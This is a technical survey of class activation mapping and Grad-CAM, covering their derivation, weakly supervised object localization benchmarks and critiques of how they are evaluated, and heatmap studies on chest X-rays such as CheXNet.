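# Class activation mapping in weakly supervised localization and medical imaging

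## How class activation mapping turns a classifier into a heatmap

Class activation mapping (CAM) shows which regions of an image raise a neural network's score for a particular class, such as "hen" or "pneumonia". It produces a heatmap laid over the image, usually with red where the evidence is strongest. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in December 2015 in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. In computer vision, CAM became the baseline for weakly supervised object localization (WSOL), which means locating an object with a model trained only on labels for whole images. In medical imaging, CAM and a generalization called Grad-CAM became common ways to show what a model responds to in an X-ray or a scan.

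### From an image to a class score

A whole-image label such as "hen" gives the class of the object but not its position. Such labels are much cheaper to collect than bounding boxes. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which Zhou and colleagues trained their networks, provides 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

The classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches the filter. The grid of results for one filter is called a feature map. The next layer takes these feature maps as input, so filters deep in the network respond to larger and more specific patterns. In one of their networks, Zhou and colleagues found filters for dog faces and body fur that counted heavily towards the class "Lakeland terrier". The last convolutional layer of their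 networks produces 1,024 feature maps of about 14 by 14 cells, each showing where one pattern occurs and how strongly.

The network then reduces this stack of maps to one number per class, the class score. A final softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Older designs such as AlexNet and VGGnet put several fully connected layers between the feature maps and the scores. Those layers mix the cells of all the maps together, which makes it hard to tell what each part of the image contributed to a score.

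In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average before the final classification step. They wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pooling gave a test error of 10.41%, compared with 11.59% for a fully connected layer and 10.88% for one with a standard remedy for overfitting. They also plotted the last feature maps, noticed that the strongest values fell roughly on the object, and suggested object detection as a next step.

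In their 2015 paper, Zhou and colleagues say outright that they did not invent global average pooling. They claim as new the observation that it allows accurate localization. The plots in *Network In Network* make that a narrow claim, but I think it is a fair one. Lin and colleagues had one feature map per class and a page of example pictures, while the CAM paper gave a formula for networks whose classes share their feature maps and measured the resulting boxes on ImageNet.

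### The map and the score

Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$. Pooling collapses each map into a single number, $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$. (Zhou and colleagues write a sum where the name promises an average; the two differ only by a constant, the number of cells.) The final layer holds one weight $w_k^c$ for every pairing of a feature map with a class, and the score of class $c$ is

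$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y).$$

Both operations are sums, so their order does not matter. Adding up over the feature maps first and over the positions second gives

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

The class activation map $M_c$ is the sum of the last feature maps, weighted by the classifier's weights for class $c$. Computing it requires no extra training and only one pass through the network.

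The map's values add up exactly to the class score if the network sums each feature over the map's cells and has no bias term (a constant that the final layer adds to each score). If the network averages instead and has a bias term, the total is the score minus the bias, multiplied by the number of cells. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude that the map is "a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the score already summarizes" and therefore not an independent measurement of the decision.

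A toy network with two 2×2 feature maps shows the arithmetic. Class A has weights of 0.5 and 1 for the two maps, and class B has weights of 1 and −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature map 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Map for class A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Map for class B | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, negatives cut off | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

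Class A scores 6, while class B scores 0 because negative values in two cells cancel the positive value of 3 in the top left cell. The heatmap usually shows negative values as zero, so class B still has a hot spot of 3 in the top left corner, as high as the peak for class A.

In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) describe the standard way to prepare a map for display, which is to drop the negative values and divide the rest by the map's maximum. The hottest cell in every image then becomes 1 and turns red, whether its raw value was 3 or 0.03, and the displayed values no longer add up to anything the network computed. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) notes that raw value ranges differ considerably between images. Scaling each map separately can therefore mislead, as Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024)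 show in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*. Their model told cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, yet a picture of a cat received a hotter "dog" map than a correctly classified dog did. They propose one colour scale for the whole dataset. Without it, a reader can compare regions within one heatmap but not one heatmap with another.

The map is also ambiguous because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose that every class in the toy network gains 2 on its weight for feature map 2. All scores rise by 8 and no probability changes, but the map for class B becomes 5, 2, 1, 0, and the top right cell changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) gives the general proof, then removes the ambiguity by training a second output layer that evaluates each class separately. On ImageNet,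 this change raised CAM's top-1 localization accuracy by between 0.01 and 1.95 percentage points across three networks, so the ambiguity seems to have little effect on the bounding boxes that trained networks produce.

### From the map to a box

The map has the same coarse resolution as the last feature maps. To lay it over the image, software enlarges it to the image's size and interpolates between cells, which gives the finished heatmap its smooth contours. In the chest X-ray network of Chapagai and colleagues, a 10 by 10 grid covers an image of 320 by 320 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

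The coarseness of the grid affects localization. Zhou and colleagues removed several late layers from the GoogLeNet network to increase the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The altered network classified slightly worse but localized better, with a top-5 localization error of 43.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original.

Turning the heatmap into a box requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as part of the object. Zhou and colleagues set it at 20% of the map's maximum value, then drew the smallest box around the largest connected region above it.

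The standard measure of such a box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. In the toy example, 20% of the maximum for class A is 0.6. Three cells exceed it, and the box around them covers the whole grid. If the object fills only the top row, the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. With the same map, a threshold of 50% would keep only the top row and raise the IoU to 1.

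*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the contest rule that Zhou and colleagues followed. A program may submit five guesses per image, each a class with a box. It succeeds if at least one guess has the right class and a box whose IoU with an object of that class exceeds 0.5. The rule allows five guesses because ImageNet gives each image a single label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program should not be penalized for identifying it. The top-5 localization error is the share of images on which all five guesses fail, and the stricter top-1 error allows only one guess.

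### Results on ImageNet

The best CAM network, GoogLeNet with global average pooling, had a top-5 localization error of 43.0% on the validation images. The table gives results on the test set.

| Method | Boxes used to train the network | Top-5 localization error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet with CAM | No | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet with CAM and box-selection rules | No | 37.1% |
| Earlier heatmap method based on backpropagation | No | 46.4% |
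| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| OverFeat | Yes | 29.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

Zhou and colleagues stress how close 37.1% comes to the 34.2% of AlexNet, which was trained with boxes. That comparison favors their method in two ways. First, the 37.1% depends on rules that use the five guesses on only three classes, with a tight and a loose box for each of the two likeliest and one loose box for the third. The team kept these rules because they helped on validation images, which have true boxes, so the procedure did use location labels at that point. Second, AlexNet is the older and weaker classifier. Against a GoogLeNet trained with boxes, the gap is 10.4 points with the rules and 16.2 without them, and Zhou and colleagues concede that there is "a long way to go".

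Most of the error comes from misplaced boxes. The network's top-5 classification error was 13.2%, so about 30 of the 43 percentage points of error come from images where the right class was among the five guesses but the box was wrong. On a set of 200 bird species, the same method placed an acceptable box in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance.

The redesign reduced classification accuracy somewhat. GoogLeNet's top-5 error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%, and its top-1 error rose by 3.1 points. VGGnet's top-5 error rose from 11.4% to 12.2%, and its top-1 error rose by 2.2 points. AlexNet's top-1 error rose by 8.5 points, but the team cut that increase to 2.3 points by adding two convolutional layers.

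Zhou and colleagues average the feature maps, whereas an earlier method took their maximum. They argue that a maximum depends on one cell, so training gains nothing from a response elsewhere on the object. An average rises with every cell that responds, so training favours finding all the distinguishing parts and therefore the object's full extent. Their test modestly supports this, since the same network had a top-5 localization error of 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling, while classifying about equally well.

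Average pooling encourages a network to use every part of an object that helps identify its class, but their own figures show that these parts can fall well short of the whole object. The maps for "briard" (a sheepdog) and "hen" highlight the animal's head, the map for "barbell" highlights the plates, and the map for "bell cote" highlights the bell. Training rewards the network for telling classes apart, and a dog's flank does little to separate a briard from other breeds. Many later methods try to widen the map.

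### Grad-CAM

CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Any other network needs surgery and retraining first. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement by taking the channel weights from gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score changes when the value in that cell changes, and a network of any design supplies it as long as its calculations are differentiable. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map and uses the average as that map's weight:

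$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big).$$

CAM and Grad-CAM agree on a network that already ends in the layers CAM requires. The score in such a network is $\sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$ plus a bias, so its gradient with respect to every cell of feature map $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$. Raising any cell by a small amount changes the score by $w_k^c/Z$ times that amount. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average of these gradients, which is also $w_k^c/Z$, so it equals CAM with its negative values removed, divided by $Z$. Scaling the map to its maximum for display cancels the division. Chapagai and colleagues checked the equality on eight chest X-rays and found a largest discrepancy of 0.0000153, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

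On ImageNet, Grad-CAM with an unaltered VGG-16 network and a threshold of 15% localized objects about as accurately as the CAM version of that network. Its top-1 localization error was lower (56.5% against 57.2%), and its top-5 localization error was higher (46.4% against 45.1%). The practical advantage was that the unaltered network kept its original classification accuracy.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. Keeping the negatives raised top-1 localization error from 59.7% to 75.0%. That is good evidence for removing them when the object is present and the task is to find it, but it doesn't show whether removing them suits a reader who wants to know if the finding is there at all. In the toy example, class B scored low because of the negative values that are missing from its heatmap.

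Averaging gradients can mislead in networks that lack CAM's architecture. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) examines networks whose final layer has a separate weight for each cell. For example, if a feature map has the values 2, 2, 0, 0 and the cell weights are 3, −1, 0, 0, the first cell adds 6 to the score and the second subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and marks both cells at 1, although the second lowered the score. HiResCAM, which the paper proposes as an alternative, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and recovers 6 and −2. In the paper's experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM often produced larger and rounder regions than the network's calculation warranted. The problem does not arise for DenseNet-121, the network behind CheXNet and many other chest X-ray models. It ends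 in average pooling and one linear layer, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap.

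## Finding objects without location labels, and how the results are measured

WSOL is meant to save the cost of drawing boxes and masks. Masks mark every pixel of an object and are so expensive that many datasets have none. CAM can locate objects without either, but its maps often cover only part of the object, and a box around a bird's head alone usually fails the 0.5 IoU test. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published five widely used methods for spreading the map over the whole object. All five still use CAM to produce the map but change the network or its training.

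- Hide-and-Seek (HaS) divides each training image into a grid and hides random patches, so the network sometimes has to recognize a bird without seeing its head.
- ACoL gives the network two classifiers. One finds the highest-scoring region and erases it from the feature maps, and the other has to learn from what remains.
- SPG sorts pixels into object, background and unsure according to the network's own activations, then uses these masks as extra training targets.
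- ADL also erases the strongest regions, but only at randomly chosen training steps and without a second classifier.
- CutMix cuts a patch out of one training image, pastes it into another and mixes the two labels accordingly.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, cite large reported gains in top-1 localization accuracy. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the reported accuracy rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for ADL. On ImageNet, it rose from 43.6% to 48.7% for the same two methods.

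These comparisons were loose, because the papers rarely tested the same network on the same dataset. For example, ADL reached 48.7% with the InceptionV3 network, while plain CAM reached 46.3% with ResNet50. Top-1 localization accuracy also requires the right class, so a better classifier can raise it even if the boxes are no better.

### Why labels for whole images are not enough

Choe and colleagues argue that WSOL is ill-posed, meaning that the training data do not contain enough information to determine where an object is. They treat an image as a collection of patches. The label "duck" means that at least one patch shows a duck, but it doesn't specify which one. CAM in effect scores each patch by how strongly it suggests the class, and patches that score above the threshold count as duck.

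Suppose that a network has learned these probabilities perfectly, from the following invented counts of patches.

| Patch shows | In duck photographs | In other photographs | Probability of "duck" | Part of the duck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 950 | 50 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Water | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.60 | No |
| Webbed feet | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Sky | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.20 | No |

A threshold of 0.7 includes the duck's head but not its feet. Lowering it to 0.5 adds the feet but also the water. No threshold selects the whole duck without the water, and more training on the same photographs would not help, because the probabilities are already exact.

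The paper proves a general version. Write $p(Y=1\mid M)$ for the probability of the class given a patch that shows cue $M$. Ties aside, a threshold that separates object from background perfectly exists if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1\mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(Y=1\mid M^{\text{bg}})} \ge 1$$

for every foreground cue $M^{\text{fg}}$ and every background cue $M^{\text{bg}}$. In other words, each part of the object must predict the class at least as well as each part of the background. Feet and water fail this condition, with a ratio of 0.50/0.60, or 0.83.

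Better data can fix the problem, because the probability for a cue depends on the share of its patches that come from duck photographs, not on how common the cue is. Adding 6,000 water patches from photographs without ducks to the training set would lower the probability for water to 6,000/16,000, or 0.375, and a threshold of 0.45 would then select the duck exactly. Choe and colleagues propose adding such background images, or more duck photographs with visible feet.

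The lemma rules out a perfect mask, which is a much higher standard than an acceptable box. A box can miss the feet or include some water and still exceed an IoU of 0.5. The lemma therefore explains why some location labels are necessary in principle, but only experiments can show how much localization accuracy drops without them.

### How location labels entered unseen

Methods that erase or hide regions need extra settings, such as how much to erase and how often. Choosing the settings that localize best requires knowing where the objects are. Choe and colleagues found that the HaS team had chosen a threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", that the HaS, ACoL and ADL papers compared settings on test images, and that the SPG team had run a grid search over thresholds. Zhou and colleagues had also used validation boxes to choose their box-selection rules for CAM. All of these practices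 are forms of location supervision, and the amount differed between papers.

A fixed threshold can also make a method appear better when it locates objects no better. Suppose that CAM gives a duck's head a value of 1, its body 0.15 and the water 0.05, while a newer method gives them 1, 0.4 and 0.1. At the usual threshold of 20%, CAM boxes only the head and the newer method boxes the whole duck. At 12%, CAM also boxes the whole duck. The regions have the same order in both maps, so the newer map is no more informative about where the duck is. Choe and colleagues show a real duck on which the HaS and ACoL maps spread further over the body than CAM's, but the best box from each map is about equally good.

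### A test with equal tuning

To fix this, they first use three separate sets of images for each dataset: a large training set with class labels only, a small tuning set with boxes or masks, and a test set used only for the final result. The team drew boxes on 10,000 additional ImageNet-style photographs (10 per class) and collected 1,000 new bird photographs (5 per class). They also used the OpenImages collection to prepare a new benchmark of 100 classes with masks, which no WSOL method had yet been fitted to.

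Each method was then tested with 30 random combinations of settings on each dataset with each of three networks (VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet50). The settings were drawn from the full range of feasible values, not just those an expert would consider sensible. The search took about 9,000 hours of GPU time.

For datasets with boxes, the measure is MaxBoxAcc, the share of images with an acceptable box at the method's best threshold:

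$$\text{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{box}_n(\tau),\, B_n)\ge 0.5\big].$$

$\text{box}_n(\tau)$ is the box that threshold $\tau$ produces on image $n$, $B_n$ is the true box, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The map is always the one for the true class, so classification errors do not affect the result. The threshold is the same for all images, but choosing it requires the true boxes of the test set. MaxBoxAcc therefore measures how well the maps locate objects at the best threshold, which a user without location labels may not find.

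For datasets with masks, pixel average precision (PxAP) measures a map across all thresholds. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of selected pixels that belong to the object and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are selected. In the duck example, with one pixel for each cue, lowering the threshold adds the head (precision 1, recall 0.5), then the water (precision 0.5, recall 0.5), then the feet (precision 0.67, recall 1). PxAP weights each precision by the increase in recall at that step, which gives 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.67 × 0.5, or 0.83. A map that ranked the feet above the water would score 1.

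Choe and colleagues added two baselines. One puts a round blob in the centre of every image, regardless of its content. The other is a simple model trained on the tuning set to learn directly which pixels belong to an object. The table gives averages over the three networks, with later methods shown as differences from CAM.

| | ImageNet (MaxBoxAcc) | CUB (MaxBoxAcc) | OpenImages (PxAP) | Average |
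|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| HaS | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Few-label model | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Centred blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

(The last average is the paper's figure. The three scores in that row in fact average 52.7.)

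Three years of work had added only 0.2 points, and even that gain is unstable. On birds, HaS raised CAM's result by 5.2 points with VGG and 4.9 with ResNet50, but lowered it by 4.4 with InceptionV3. CAM beats the centered blob by only about 11 points, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

The few-label model used 10 images per class on ImageNet and 5 on CUB. For OpenImages, the paper gives 5 in one place and 25 in another. With ResNet50, the model overtook CAM at one or two labelled images per class on CUB and OpenImages, and at eight to ten on ImageNet. Its 92.0 on CUB is less surprising given that every photograph shows a bird, so one image per species provides 200 examples of the same kind of object. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so eight to ten images per class means drawing boxes on 8,000 to 10,000 images, which takes real labelling effort.

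### Does the critique hold up?

Choe and colleagues later corrected two of their choices. They had tested each network at the point in training where it localized best on the tuning set. That point often came early, when results still fluctuated, so they concluded that the peaks were partly noise and tested the networks at the end of training instead. They also replaced MaxBoxAcc with MaxBoxAccV2, which averages results at IoU levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers every box the map produces, not only the one around its largest region. With both corrections, CAM averaged 61.2 and all five later methods scored 0.3 to 2.0 points lower.

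The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), also scores the bird images using masks. CAM averages 64.5, the best later method is 0.5 points behind, and the blob scores 50.5. The few-label model, with its own settings now properly tuned on part of the labelled images, falls to 72.3. It still beats CAM, starting at one image per class on CUB and OpenImages and three on ImageNet.

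The journal version also reports classification and localization separately. HaS and ACoL classified better than CAM by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average but localized worse. Their better classification may explain part of the progress that earlier papers reported in top-1 localization. Heatmaps made from gradients with respect to the input pixels did not beat CAM either. The best averaged 57.5 on OpenImages, against 60.5 for CAM.

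The result on birds depends on how the maps are scaled, however. Choe and colleagues rescaled each map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. If a map has an unusually low minimum, this raises all its other values, including the background, and the box can grow to cover the whole picture. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, which Choe co-wrote, repeats the comparison with other ways of scaling. When the team divided only by the maximum, HaS scored 65.4 on CUB and CutMix 64.1, compared with 62.4 for CAM. On ImageNet the best method led CAM by about 0.1 points, and on OpenImages CAM stayed first. With the same scaling but masks instead of boxes, the journal version gives HaS and CutMix smaller leads of 0.5 and 1.1 points on birds.

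In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, also published in 2020, Bae, Noh and Kim instead changed how CAM is computed. They identified three reasons why the map covers only a small part of the object.

The first problem is that global average pooling divides every feature map's total by the size of the whole grid, however small the active area. In an example from Bae and colleagues, a feature map for a bird's head averages 2.5 and one for its body averages 9.9, although their peaks are similar. Training compensates with weights of 0.04 and 0.01, so both add about 0.1 to the class score. But CAM applies those weights to the original values, before averaging, which makes the head about four times as bright as the body. To fix this, Bae and colleagues average only the cells above a threshold.

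Negative weights also darken parts of the object. A feature that detects furry bodies may have a negative weight for "dog" because cats have furry bodies too, even though it responds to the dog's body. Bae and colleagues therefore set all negative weights to zero. Finally, they base the threshold on the map's 90th percentile instead of its maximum, because a few extreme values can push a threshold based on the maximum too high.

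Together, these changes raised CAM's top-1 localization accuracy by an average of 14.18 points on CUB and 2.84 on ImageNet. Those results use one fixed threshold, so they are open to Choe and colleagues' objection. PxAP avoids this problem, and it rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points on OpenImages.

*Normalization Matters* tests two of the changes at the best threshold for each method. The percentile rule raised CAM's score on ImageNet from 62.4 to 63.6 but lowered it on CUB from 61.1 to 60.2 and on OpenImages from 60.0 to 57.2. Removing negative weights helped much more. CutMix scored 78.2 on CUB with that change, while none of the three networks exceeded 62.8 without it under the same scaling. This is the best evidence that researchers could improve substantially on CAM without training on location labels, at least for birds, whose classes share most of their features.

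### When no location labels exist

Choe and colleagues recommend plain CAM when there are no location labels. CAM has only two settings, the learning rate and the resolution of the map, and is among the methods least sensitive to a poor choice of settings. Across random settings with ResNet50, its results on OpenImages had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On CUB, the standard deviations for ACoL and ADL were 11.9 and 9.8 points, and 43% of ACoL's training runs failed to converge.

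Untuned CAM can still score lower than a method that ignores the image. In the journal version of their paper, Choe and colleagues report 45.0% on CUB for CAM with random settings and 54.4% for the centred blob, which does well because most of the birds are near the middle. A CAM score therefore means little without a baseline for position. The same problem arises on chest X-rays, where position controls provide that baseline.

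### Methods from 2025

Recent papers differ in whether they use the measures that Choe and colleagues proposed, and in what their networks learned from beforehand.

Oh and Noh use these measures to test a second output layer that scores each class separately. The layer raised CAM's MaxBoxAccV2 on ImageNet by 0.25 to 1.47 points and its PxAP on OpenImages by 1.13 to 1.94 points. With Grad-CAM, the results ranged from a gain of 7.68 points on ImageNet with VGG-16 to a loss of 1.48 points on OpenImages with InceptionV3. The method needs no training on image-text pairs.

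*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) also works with ordinary classifiers. It adds up positive gradients from several layers, then averages the result within groups of pixels with similar features, so that the map's edges follow the object's edges. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, it reached a top-1 localization accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 47.2% for LayerCAM, an earlier method that combines several layers, and 43.6% for Grad-CAM.

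That result uses a fixed threshold of 35%, but Region-CAM also led when scores were averaged over all thresholds, with 35.5% against 27.3% for LayerCAM and 26.6% for Grad-CAM. Cai and Abhayaratne do not report MaxBoxAcc or PxAP, and they compare Region-CAM with the original CAM only on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. On the training images of PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, the average IoU over classes was 46.5% for the original CAM and 60.1% for Region-CAM.

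*TeD-Loc* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores, with a MaxBoxAcc of 75.6 on ImageNet and 98.7 on CUB. Choe and colleagues had measured 63.5 and 68.8 for CAM. TeD-Loc builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text using 400 million pairs from the web. Grad-CAM applied to CLIP, with no further training, already scores 74.2 and 92.8 when given the true class, and TeD-Loc trains on object and background labels taken from these heatmaps. Most of its lead over CAM was therefore already present in CLIP's heatmaps. CLIP's training text gives no coordinates, but it provides much richer supervision than one class label per image, so TeD-Loc and CAM did not learn from the same information.

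Some methods without image-text training also score well above CAM. In *TeD-Loc*, Murtaza and colleagues list scores of 72.0 on ImageNet and 94.6 on CUB for BAS, which suppresses background regions and uses InceptionV3. Choe and colleagues measured 65.3 and 62.1 for CAM with the same network. But the *TeD-Loc* comparison omits plain CAM and does not show how much location data was used to tune each competing method, so BAS's 6.7-point lead on ImageNet may partly reflect unequal tuning.

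## Heatmaps on chest X-rays, from CheXNet to comparison with radiologists

Radiology has the kind of data WSOL was designed for. Hospitals store hundreds of thousands of X-rays with written reports, and software can extract whole-image labels such as "pneumonia" from the reports at little cost. Outlining the pneumonia requires a radiologist, because the crowd workers who label photographs lack medical training. CAM needs only whole-image labels, so it offered a way to locate each finding without outlines.

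### ChestX-ray14 and its labels

In *ChestX-ray8* (2017), Wang, Peng and colleagues released 108,948 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, with labels for eight findings. Later that year, they expanded the collection to 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings, and it became known as ChestX-ray14.

Their software searched each report for disease terms and discarded any that were negated or uncertain. It had to analyze the grammar of each sentence to recognize, for example, that "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" rules out all three conditions. On a separate set of human-annotated reports, 90% of the labels it extracted were correct, and it found 91% of the annotated labels.

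That test compared the labels only with reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, checked the labels against the X-rays themselves. He looked at 50 X-rays for each label and judged whether the finding was visible, first under a rule that accepted anything plausible and then under one closer to clinical practice.

| Label | Correct according to reports | Visible, generous rule | Visible, clinical rule |
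|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |

With one reader and 50 images per label, a figure of 70% could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, but the failure on emphysema is far larger than that. Most of the X-rays labeled emphysema showed air under the skin, which doctors also call emphysema, instead of the lung disease.

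The pneumothorax labels look accurate, but 80% of the X-rays with this label showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among the labeled X-rays without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right. A network can therefore do well on this label by detecting the tube, and a test set from the same hospital would not reveal that.

Later datasets have similar problems. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 images from each of two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. They disagreed with each other about the label on roughly a fifth of the images, so faulty labels only partly explain the low agreement.

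ChestX-ray14 also includes 984 boxes on 880 X-rays, covering eight of the 14 findings. The radiologist who drew them knew which finding the label named. Wang and colleagues used such boxes to test class activation maps from networks trained on labels alone. They scored each predicted box mainly by the share of its area that fell inside the hand-drawn box. When at least half of the predicted area had to fall inside, the maps located 88% of enlarged hearts, 38% of pneumonias and 1% of nodules.

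### CheXNet

Later in 2017, a Stanford team trained a pneumonia detector, CheXNet, on ChestX-ray14 (Rajpurkar, Irvin et al., 2017). The model shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, which produces feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Global average pooling and a single output turn these into a probability of pneumonia. To make the heatmap, the team used the CAM formula to take a weighted sum of the feature maps and enlarged the result to overlay the X-ray, so each cell covers about 2% of the image.

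The team compared CheXNet with four radiologists on 420 X-rays, using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of cases found). CheXNet scored 0.435, with a 95% interval of 0.387 to 0.481, and the radiologists averaged 0.387, with an interval of 0.330 to 0.442. The estimated difference was 0.051, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero. One radiologist scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet.

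The main weakness is that nobody knew which patients had pneumonia. CheXNet's score was its average agreement with the four radiologists, and each radiologist's score was their average agreement with the other three and CheXNet. A reader whose judgments fall near the middle of the group therefore scores well, whether or not those judgments are correct.

The readers also saw only a frontal view and no patient history. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view. The trade publication Practical Patient Care reported the further objection that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis for which an X-ray is only one piece of evidence.

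A version of CheXNet for all 14 findings had an average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.841. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that CheXNet's 0.841 comes from a random split of the data. The same architecture reached 0.814 on the official split, where a newer model, EVA-X-B, reaches 0.835.

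Rajpurkar and colleagues presented the heatmaps as six examples with captions by a radiologist. They did not measure how often the maps marked the right place, although they could have used the bounding boxes in ChestX-ray14. One example shows a pneumothorax in a patient with a chest tube, and the radiologist wrote that the model detected the abnormal lung. Most training X-rays labeled with pneumothorax also showed a tube, so one image is not enough to tell whether the network had learned to recognize the pneumothorax or the tube.

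### Seven heatmap methods against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, made the missing comparison between heatmaps and radiologists. They studied ten findings on 668 test X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection of 224,316 images. They excluded pneumonia because they too considered it a clinical diagnosis.

Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others separately outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their outlines made it possible to score radiologists on the same scale as the heatmaps. The team released part of the data as CheXlocalize, and later studies use both its validation and test images.

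The seven methods were Grad-CAM, its relatives Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, three methods that trace the score back to individual pixels (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation), and Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the score changes. The team measured the average IoU with the reference outlines and the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the reference outline. A heatmap can count as a hit despite little overlap, as did one effusion heatmap with an IoU of only 0.078.

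Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 did best overall. In the final version of the study, its average overlap was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' (95% interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). The overlap gap was 26.6% in a July 2022 preprint.

Lung lesions had the largest gaps, with 76.2% less overlap and a 65.9% lower hit rate. Across findings, Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular regions, as expected from a coarse grid. Localization could be poor even when classification was accurate. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUROC of 0.969, but its heatmap hit the target in only 35.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists.

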